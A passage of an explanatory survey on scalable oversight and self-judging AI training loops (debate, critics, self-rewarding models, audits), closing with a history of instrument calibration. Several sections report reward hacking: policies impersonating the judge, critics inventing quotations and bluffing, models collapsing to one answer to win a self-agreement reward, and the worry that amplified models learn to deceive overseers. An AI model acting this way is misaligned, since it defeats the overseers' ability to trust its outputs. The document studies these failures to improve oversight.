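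Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put voting to an extreme test. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs one at a time and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, produced each move, and the system kept sampling until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, then

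chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the system would solve the whole puzzle 34% of the time. A lead of four raises this to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the cost of very long tasks stays manageable. The actual model was more reliable than 99%, and with a lead of three it made every move correctly.

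The errors weren't completely independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but this happened on many more when the researchers accepted long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers reduced the number, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The success also depended on help that a judge of essays wouldn't have. The prompt contained a correct strategy for the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out, and a program could check whether two votes agreed by testing for an exact match.

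Distillation can lose accuracy as well. In the 2018 experiments, X was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate than X had been on questions that needed one fewer level of splitting, because it relied on several correct answers from X. These losses stayed small enough for X to learn all five tasks. Distillation might remove some errors that have no pattern, as in the experiments where a student outperformed its teacher, but it would preserve errors that all the copies share.

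### Whether hard thinking divides into parts

Christiano describes a difficult case for his own proposal, in which copies of H, a person who has never encountered calculus, must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each copy works for only one day, and none can learn the theory in that time. The copies would have to spread the understanding among themselves and still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

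Yudkowsky asks how people who know arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the end of their one day, would invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. He chose it because it has no simple everyday metaphor. If the group succeeded, they would probably be carrying out a procedure that none of them understood, so their good intentions would give no assurance about what it was doing. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who produces fluent Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word. Yudkowsky remarks that such a person could not express a preference when the system ordered food.

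In reply, Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can carry out a harmful process, and that amplification works only if it can increase capability without creating such a process. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide cognitive work, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would resolve it.

They also disagreed about imitation. The proposal appealed to Yudkowsky because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy, whereas a system trained to win a person's approval might learn to deceive that person. But he expected an imitation that good to require a dangerously powerful model. Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible either, and instead proposed that a more capable overseer, produced by amplification, inspect each new model's reasoning for harmful side effects.

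If H asks several copies of X for a plan and accepts the first one that looks good, distillation also favours whatever produces attractive plans quickly. After several rounds, X may have become very good at persuading H, and H can't easily check this because the summaries and forecasts H relies on also come from copies of X. Good behaviour on small tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the larger tasks in later rounds either. Christiano hopes that each model will try to help its user and leave the user in control, and that training can instil this disposition more easily, and with more tolerance for error, than a complete set of human values. Nobody has established that the disposition would last through many rounds.

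### Debate

A grader can also get help from a model whose reward depends on finding flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models, Alice and Bob, answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides who wins, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the passport problem and its solution once the debaters have raised them, rather than think of them unaided.

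A debate can stay short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly claims 15 up to 50, she has to claim 11 from 51 to 100, where there are only 10. Bob, her opponent, points to that half, and Alice divides it again. After at most seven divisions, she has to defend a false claim about a single number, for example that 99 is prime. The judge only has to check the additions and test that number. The same procedure takes 300 divisions for all the numbers below 2³⁰⁰, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

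Irving and colleagues describe the gain in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They assume the judge can do only computations whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

| What the judge sees | Questions it can decide | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Those it can work out quickly | P |
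| The question and a proposed solution | Those with a solution it can check quickly | NP |
| A statement by Alice and a reply by Bob | Those where some statement survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length may grow with the question | Those solvable with moderate memory, however long they take | PSPACE |

Written as a formula, Alice wins a debate with one statement each if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

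Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is 1 if the judge sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Any problem in PSPACE can be written in this alternating form, so a debate with perfect play can decide it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to examine very little of the debate, because the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

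These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final check. The practical value of debate also depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments must test this in each setting. In their small test, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

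### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that are all hard. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 subclaims. Both sides know that one is false, but neither can tell which. Bob has to point to the false one, so he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers rules under which the honest side can win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge.

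In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice, the prover, still supplies the subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to assign each one a probability. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, Bob wins. An obfuscated argument therefore fails, because Alice can't show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong.

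They prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the opponent. An honest prover can also always win if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the earlier definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

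The stability requirement excludes some correct arguments. If a proof has 1,024 independent steps that must all hold, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 36%, so Bob could defeat the proof without identifying an error. A case built on many overlapping tests of a computer program is more robust, because no single test decides the outcome. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. This is safer than accepting them, but a policy would receive no reward for some correct work.

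### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of debate in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one model to play both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker, frozen judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used an answer key to measure progress but withheld it from training, except in a separate comparison run.

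| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The judge model could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, and the policy surpassed that accuracy even without a critic. But with the judge alone, accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic. Without an answer key, a developer wouldn't have known when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice than the two-point gain.

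The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, until the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. They expect players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed about errors. Letting Alice reply to the critic then nearly restored the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge, so the benefit isn't guaranteed even in mathematics.

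Whether a critic helps seems to depend on what it can add. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges' verdicts on programming and logic problems without training a policy. In three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, a critic improved the verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The judges in these pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In Rad and colleagues' theory, that would increase J and speed up learning.

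In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its critiques made no difference. The judges also checked the solutions much less often after a critic had given its opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before training. In the successful pairings, a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

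### DeepSeekMath-V2

Spending more computation on grading can also produce new training data for the grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model to write mathematical proofs. A program can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language, so they first trained a grader to list a proof's flaws and score it 0, 0.5 or 1.

The outside signal enters at this stage, from mathematical experts who scored a sample of proofs. The judge's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs. But a judge could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The experts therefore also scored the judge's analyses, and the researchers trained a second judge to check whether the reported flaws were real. With its help, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96,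 and the scores were no less accurate.

The judge then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, and the judge needed new labelled examples. The researchers had the judge analyse each new proof many times and used repeated checks to confirm any flaws it reported. If enough analyses gave the lowest score and the flaws they cited were confirmed, the proof received that score as its label. If no analysis found a real flaw, the label was 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. Training on these labels taught the judge to find flaws in one analysis that had previously taken many.

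If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, eight independent analyses have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. Confirming a flaw is easier than discovering it, so repeated checks can remove false alarms with little extra work. But if the judge never notices a flaw, the proof passes every analysis and enters the training data with a perfect score. The procedure therefore makes the judge better at catching errors it already catches sometimes, but reinforces its tendency to miss the others.

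In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced the experts' labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgments, but give no figure. The judge still retained what it had learned from the experts' earlier scores.

Experts also marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Before the researchers trained the model to assess its own work, they had asked it to write and assess a proof in a single attempt. It tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate judge could easily find flaws.

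## What happens when a model is its own grader for many rounds

DeepSeekMath-V2 labelled its own training data in the last rounds, but its judge had already learned from experts' scores. In a *self-judging loop*, the model's own verdicts supply the reward in every round. The policy and the judge are the same model, so each round of training changes both, and the judge might improve or get worse along with the answers.

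### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) made this kind of loop well known. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them using a grading prompt. An algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of these answers, making the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. The retrained model writes and scores the next batch. The model became better at both answering and judging. The paper calls this "a kind of virtuous circle" but predicts that the improvement will level off.

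This procedure trains the model to answer and improves its judging only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also act as a *meta-judge*, which judges the model's own judgments. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model compare its written judgments of that answer in pairs. All four rounds trained the model on pairs of answers, and the first two also trained it on pairs of judgments.

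The table shows how often a GPT-4 model preferred the trained model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for length.

| Stage | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| After training on human rankings | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding had almost stopped helping by the fourth round, while meta-rewarding still added four points. Training the judge apparently delayed the plateau, but four rounds are too few to show for how long.

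People also contributed more than the names of these methods suggest. Before the first round, the model learned to judge from answers that human volunteers had ranked. The researchers also knew that the judge favoured long answers, a bias that the loop could not have discovered by itself and that would have made the answers longer in every round. They countered it by choosing the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

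Other loops got worse sooner. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama-3 model that judged its own answers had a win rate of 20.3% after one round, 21.8% after two and 16.9% after three. The researchers reused prompts each round and suspected that new ones would have reduced the drop.

### Agreement without correctness

A self-grading loop can stop harmlessly when the answers become too alike to rank. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers to each problem, taking a new vote at every step. When they trained it on 30 competition problems, it soon gave the same answer to a problem in nearly every attempt. All the attempts then earned the same reward, so training had no further effect and accuracy stayed at its improved level.

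The researchers also trained for longer on DAPO, a larger set of 17,398 problems taken mostly from a competition mathematics website. Accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did with an answer key. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with the key eventually reached, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

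Answering "1" to every problem is the best possible policy for this reward, because the model then always agrees with itself and all 32 attempts get the full reward. The collapse is also hard to reverse, because once "1" wins every vote, training doesn't reward any other answer. The same thing happens on a single problem when a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the smaller set was safe because it had only 30 problems, so the model could reach agreement by settling on one line of reasoning for each. When new problems keep arriving, it is easier to reach agreement by giving the same answer to all of them. Training on 12,000 easier problems also ended in collapse, but only after more than two passes through the set.

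Two of their remedies don't require correct answers. One is to take all the votes from the starting model and keep them fixed. Giving the same answer to every problem then earns a reward only where that answer won the original vote. Training became stable, and the model did about as well as it had at its best with changing votes. This casts some doubt on the idea that changing votes explain the large gains Zuo and colleagues found. The other remedy is to train only on the third of the problems where the model's attempts agree most. The model then kept improving through three passes and came close to the accuracy of training on the full set with the answer key.

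Using a small outside signal to decide when to stop training also works. The researchers set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when the model's accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its maximum at that point.

### Drift in the judge's standard

In these experiments, the answers changed but the grading rule stayed the same. When a language model does the grading, its standard can change too. For example, Li and colleagues trained a judge on its own verdicts, and it accepted fewer answers in every round. They describe this ongoing work only briefly and give no figures.

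The answers stayed the same, so the change must have come from the judge. Each critique looked reasonable on its own, and someone who checked only a few from the latest round could easily have missed the trend.

A moderate drift of this kind need not harm a policy, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores. It becomes a problem when few differences are left. If a yes/no judge accepts 2% of answers, 85% of groups of eight contain no accepted answer and so provide no training signal.

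A judge can also drift towards leniency. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that puts objects in a basket. A classifier labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and the researchers retrained the robot's policy on the apparent successes and the classifier on its own labels. In one run, the classifier's new training data contained no failures, and it then failed to recognise the next policy's failures. This was rare. When the researchers repeated the keep-or-roll-back decisions with a classifier frozen before the loop began, only 7 of 114 came out differently, and no run kept a different policy.

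### Training a judge without correct verdicts

One could address a drifting judge by training it instead of the policy. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) did this without using correct verdicts in the reward. The judge reads an answer and a rubric, writes out its reasoning, and answers "yes" or "no" for each criterion. A copy of the same model, the *checker*, then scores the judge's reasoning, and this score is the reward. *RecurSE* updates the checker after every step, so it changes with the judge.

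In the first design, the checker also answered "yes" or "no" to each item. Training that made the model say "yes" more often as a judge also made it say "yes" more often as a checker, which raised its own reward. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, while the judge's accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then had the checker give a single score from 0 to 4. The reward rose by a similar amount, from 0.48 to 0.66, but accuracy rose by 6.3 points.

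The improvement didn't last. The table follows a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B through 200 steps.

| Test of the judge | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria, labels checked by people | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Agreement with physicians on medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Criteria for professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
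| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

After step 130, accuracy kept rising on the difficult criteria, which most resembled the training data, but fell on all the others. The checker had become lenient and gave 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning, so the scores differed too little to guide training. It also sometimes supported those scores with invented quotations.

To decide when to stop, the researchers measured both roles on 100 prompts every ten steps:

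validity = (judge's accuracy + 2 × checker's accuracy) / 3

The checker's accuracy is 1 minus its average error as a fraction of the four-point scale. It counts twice toward validity because training depends on the difference between two of the checker's scores, and both may be wrong. Validity peaked at 0.74 at step 130, when the judge was right on 73.7% of the criteria and the checker's scores were off by 1.03 points on average. If the researchers had looked only at the judge's accuracy, they would have stopped at step 180, with a judge that was worse than the starting model on two of four separate tests.

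These checks are an outside signal. A language model drafted the correct labels for the 100 prompts, about 250 verdicts in all, and people verified them. The labels never enter the reward, but the researchers use them to choose which of 20 saved versions to keep. A choice among 20 options carries at most 4.3 bits of information, far too little to teach a judge about medicine or summaries. The researchers can use the labels only to detect when the loop has started to do harm.

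Even that was essential for only one of the three models they trained. At step 200, the other two were still better than their starting versions on all four separate tests. But the researchers needed correct labels to find out which models were at risk. The training also relied on existing rubrics and on answers from a pool of 16 models, so it was never a completely closed loop.

The experiment counts against a general rule that Li and colleagues come close to stating, that a judge must stay fixed to be useful. With a frozen checker, the judge never got above 62.7% on the difficult criteria. Its score on the medical answers reached 85.0%, almost as high as with the changing checker, but later fell to 76.0%, well below where it had started.

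### An audit that answers yes or no

A stopping rule can preserve the best version but can't help the loop continue. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested an outside check that runs in every round. In each loop, a language model wrote a program to play an Atari game, along with tests for that program, and revised both for ten rounds. The model's parameters stayed the same.

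The models' own tests were almost worthless as evidence of how well their programs played. Seven models each worked on five games, and all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the tests of the model that wrote them. Yet 15 of the 35 did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's Pong program got a perfect score on the model's tests but lost by 21 points, the worst possible result.

Guo and colleagues state the general limit as an inequality. Any rule for accepting revisions makes two kinds of error, rejecting good revisions and accepting bad ones. If the rule uses only evidence that the model can see, then

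rate of wrong rejections + rate of wrong acceptances ≥ 1 − D

where D measures how differently that evidence is distributed for good and bad revisions. Suppose the only evidence is whether a revision passes the model's tests, and that 95% of good revisions and 90% of bad ones pass. D is then 0.05. Accepting everything that passes means rejecting 5% of the good revisions and accepting 90% of the bad ones, and no other rule has a smaller total. More careful self-assessment helps only if it finds evidence that separates the two groups.

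The proposed remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), lets the model keep its tests but no longer uses them to decide whether to accept a revision. Instead, a separate program plays the old and new versions in hidden games and restores the old one if the new one scores clearly worse. The model learns only whether the program accepted its revision, which amounts to at most ten bits of information over ten rounds.

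The table gives average scores in the game Breakout over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human player 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Own tests decide | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
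| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Showing the model the audit's scores never improved results and sometimes made them worse, presumably because the model could then optimize for those scores. However, the runs varied widely, with a spread of 26 points on either side of the 35.1 score.

The table also overstates the audit's contribution, because the conditions produced different numbers of revisions. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of revisions, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests could trigger a return to an old version, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain therefore came from being able to restore old versions.

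SEAL can protect a good program only after the model has written one. Two of four models still lost every point in Pong when using SEAL. The audit can also be wrong, because it uses a limited number of games. In one run it accepted a revision that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8.

### Judge error and failure to transfer

An audit needs to test different conditions from those in the loop, and Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters. In their framework, SealedLoop, the loop's own judge reports a gain for each new policy, and a hidden evaluation measures the gain under conditions that the loop never sees. The difference has two parts:

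reported gain − hidden gain = judge error + transfer gap

*Judge error* is the reported gain minus the true gain on the loop's own data. The *transfer gap* is that true gain minus the gain under the hidden conditions. Suppose the judge of a driving policy reports a gain of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, the true gain on the same roads is 0.05, and the policy's score falls by 0.09 in another city. A perfect judge would remove the judge error of 0.03 but not the transfer gap of 0.14.

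With the robot arm, the problem was judge error. One policy often left the object on the edge of the basket, which looks like a success, and the classifier accepted 65 of that policy's 196 failures. In simulated driving, poor transfer to new scenes mattered more than judge error. Some policies gained about 0.05 on the loop's own test scenes but lost between 0.075 and 0.107 in Boston, which no training round had used. Even a judge that made no errors on the loop's scenes would have kept 8 of 15 such policies. The same policies also lost between 0.038 and 0.064 on new drives through the training cities. About 70% of the drop from the loop's own scenes to Boston therefore occurred even within the training cities, which suggests that the policies had mostly overfitted to particular scenes.

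SealedLoop keeps a new policy only if a statistical test on the hidden conditions confirms a gain. The test compares the old and new policies case by case and stops when the evidence is clear enough, with at most a 5% chance of a wrong verdict. On driving policies whose true gains the researchers knew, it accepted 11 of 12 improvements and none of 59 losses. In a loop designed to improve, the driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when selection was based on this test, to 0.649 when it was based on the loop's own judge, and to 0.689 when it was based on the true scores on the loop's own scenes. The gains from using the true scores transferred, and the hidden test had rejected some small gains that it couldn't confirm.

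Each test produces a single decision, as in SEAL, but requires a lot of evidence. Testing 45 candidate driving policies involved scoring 354,754 camera frames, or about 7,900 per decision. A loop may therefore need only a few bits from outside, but the developer has to collect far more data to make those bits reliable. A simulator can score thousands of frames with little effort, whereas people would have to do much of the scoring for essays or research reports.

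### Asking people when progress stalls

An audit can reject a bad policy, but it can't correct the judge's mistakes. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriFine, a system in which people correct the judge. The policy takes in driving video, describes what matters in the scene and plans a path. The judge scores the description and the plan, and GRPO trains the policy on the scores.

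VeriFine also tracks the policy's performance on 2,134 scenes with human annotations. It requests human scoring when progress on those scenes stalls or when the judge's rewards rise without a matching improvement there. People then score cases on which the judge was uncertain or inconsistent. A language model revises the judge's rubric to bring the judge's scores as close to the human scores as it can, then returns the remaining disagreements to the people, who may correct the judge, clarify the rubric or change their own scores.

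The 612 scored scenarios included 433 ordinary and 179 difficult ones. After the first round, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with people's scores on ordinary scenarios but only 0.07 on difficult ones. The next revision of the judge raised the correlation on difficult scenarios to 0.74. The policy's score rose from 60.6 before training to 67.3, 70.6 and 71.6 after the three rounds. Each round trained a new policy from the same starting model with the same budget, so longer training can't explain the later gains. But the researchers also changed the training examples between rounds, so the better judge may explain only part of those gains.

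The system had outside signals besides the 612 scenarios. Its judge was a small model trained to imitate Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, and the system used the annotated scenes to decide when to ask for help.

The policy scores come from a separate, fixed judge that compares each output with human annotations. When the loop's final judge scores the same policies, the total gain is about 15 points instead of 11. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to safe plans that differ from what the human driver did, which only the loop's judge can credit. They may well be right, but a policy that had learned to exploit that judge's remaining errors would produce the same difference.

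## Calibrating instruments and judges without an outside standard

The audits that protected self-judging loops all relied on a standard from outside the loop, such as hidden games or human-annotated scenes. Toolmakers had no such standard when they made the first accurately flat surfaces, and neither did physicists when they made the first thermometers, so they compared imperfect instruments with each other. A developer with several imperfect judges and no answer key can try the same thing, but some errors don't show up in such comparisons.

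### Three plates

Two metal plates can fit together perfectly without being flat, because one may be domed and the other hollowed to match. The engineer Joseph Whitworth solved this problem with a third plate, as Weinhoffer explains in *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (2017). A worker first rubs two plates together with a fine abrasive until they fit. The worker then rubs the third plate against the domed one, which leaves the third plate hollow as well. The two hollow plates touch only around their edges, so rubbing them together wears those edges down. By repeating this with each pair in turn, the worker makes all three plates flatter without any precision tools.

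Let A, B and C be the heights of the three plates' surfaces above a perfect plane at some point. Two facing plates fit together at that point if their heights add up to zero. If A + B = 0 and C + A = 0, then B and C both equal −A. If B + C = 0 as well, then −2A = 0, so all three heights are zero.

Makers of precision optics measure the errors instead of grinding them away. They place two glass flats face to face and shine light through them, and the resulting pattern of fringes reveals the sum of the two errors at each point. One measurement can't divide that sum between the two flats, but three measurements can:

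A = ((A + B) + (C + A) − (B + C)) / 2

If A + B is 5 nanometres, B + C is 1 and C + A is 2, then A is (5 + 2 − 1) / 2 = 3, B is 2 and C is −1. *Three-Flat Test Solutions based on Simple Mirror Symmetry* (Griesmann, 2006) describes three-flat tests as the archetype of "absolute" tests, which separate the errors of the reference from those of the part under test.

This simple version works only along one line across the plates. When two plates face each other, the left side of one meets the right side of the other, and some errors cancel in every pairing. If all three plates have the same twist, with two opposite corners raised and the other two lowered, raised corners meet lowered ones and every pair fits perfectly, although no plate is flat. *Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions* (Ai and Wyant, 1993) shows that rotating one plate by 90° reveals the twist, because raised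 corners then meet raised corners. Finer twists require rotations of 45°, 22.5° and so on, each of which reveals half of the components still unknown. Even with plates, an error that all of them share can go undetected in every pairwise comparison until someone changes the arrangement.

### Thermometers

Temperature is harder to calibrate than flatness because nobody can observe it directly. NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* describe what he calls the *problem of nomic measurement*. Measuring a temperature means observing something else, such as the height of a column of mercury, and converting it using a law that connects the two. But testing that law would require already knowing the temperatures.

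Early thermometers with different fluids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, which fixed the ends of the scale, but disagreed at temperatures in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 25° | 22° | 5° |
| 50° | 44° | 26° |
| 75° | 70° | 57° |
| 100° | 100° | 100° |

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. When the calculation gave 40 on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

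In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other, a property called *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal glass read 360.5° and one made of ordinary glass read 354°. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3° of each other up to about 340°, so this type passed. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside the apparatus to correct for a little air in its thin tubes. This didn't invalidate the test, because the correction was small and the test depended only on whether the final readings agreed.

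The comparability test assumes only that a body has one temperature at a time. Because it assumes so little, it can rule out an instrument but can't show that one is accurate. Several types of thermometer could have passed the test while disagreeing with each other, and Regnault's results did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature.

Chang calls the longer process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, recounts how this worked for temperature. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids expand in rough agreement with their sensations, built instruments on that basis, and then trusted the instruments over the sensations. Caves, for example, feel warmer in winter, but the instruments show that they are warmer in summer. A standard can thus correct the one it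 grew out of, as a self-judging loop would have to do to keep improving. But Chang does not think such progress amounts to getting closer to the truth, because scientists assess each stage by criteria internal to their practice, such as consistency and precision.

### Instruments that share an error

Johann Gmelin, who travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120° Fahrenheit with a mercury thermometer. The reading was wrong because the mercury had frozen. According to the NYU notes, Gmelin trusted the thermometer because it was not subject to the same deception as the senses. A second mercury thermometer would not have exposed the error, because its mercury would have frozen too.

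Instruments that work in different ways are a better check. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which converts heat into an electric current, and got −40.5° Celsius. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree, and Pouillet had already compared the thermocouple with an air thermometer.

Even so, it can be unclear why agreement should count as evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his conversion to Fahrenheit put the melting point of gold at 5,237°. Critics preferred other methods, such as the expansion of metals and the melting of ice. Chang argues that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". They agreed only loosely, putting gold's melting point between 1,301° and 2,590°, but that range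 does include the modern value of about 1,948°.

In *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, Jalloh (2024) states the general objection. To calibrate a new instrument against an old one, scientists must assume that both measure the same quantity. They can then correct errors until the two agree, but that agreement isn't independent evidence for the assumption. The risk is greatest where only the new instrument works, because nothing would reveal an error that appears only there. Jalloh accepts circular support between instruments as long as some support also comes from outside. One outside check is that both sides of a physical equation must have the same dimensions, so a mass can equal only another mass.

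Isaac answers the objection by arguing that different methods can converge only if the world allows it. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several unrelated ways. Jean Perrin inferred it from the random motion of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan inferred it from the electric charge on oil drops, where the same random motion was only a source of noise. There was no reason to expect an error in one method to appear in the other, yet the results were similar. Isaac adds that precision can't be a matter of convention. Scientists can keep a classification by redrawing its categories, but the distances between numbers are fixed in advance, so repeated measurements draw closer together only if the thing being measured is stable. Isaac concludes that successful measurements reveal stable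 points in the world, even if the theory of what those points are turns out to be wrong.

Neither part of this reply carries over easily to language models. Developers train different models on much of the same text, so two judges may be more like two mercury thermometers than like Perrin's method and Millikan's. Isaac also excludes procedures that only sort things into categories or rank them. A judge that answers "good" or "bad" only sorts, and a quality score from 0 to 9 may only rank, since the step from 6 to 7 may not be the same size as the step from 7 to 8. If the judge gives an essay a 7 every time, that consistency may come from the judge rather than the essay.

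### From plates to judges

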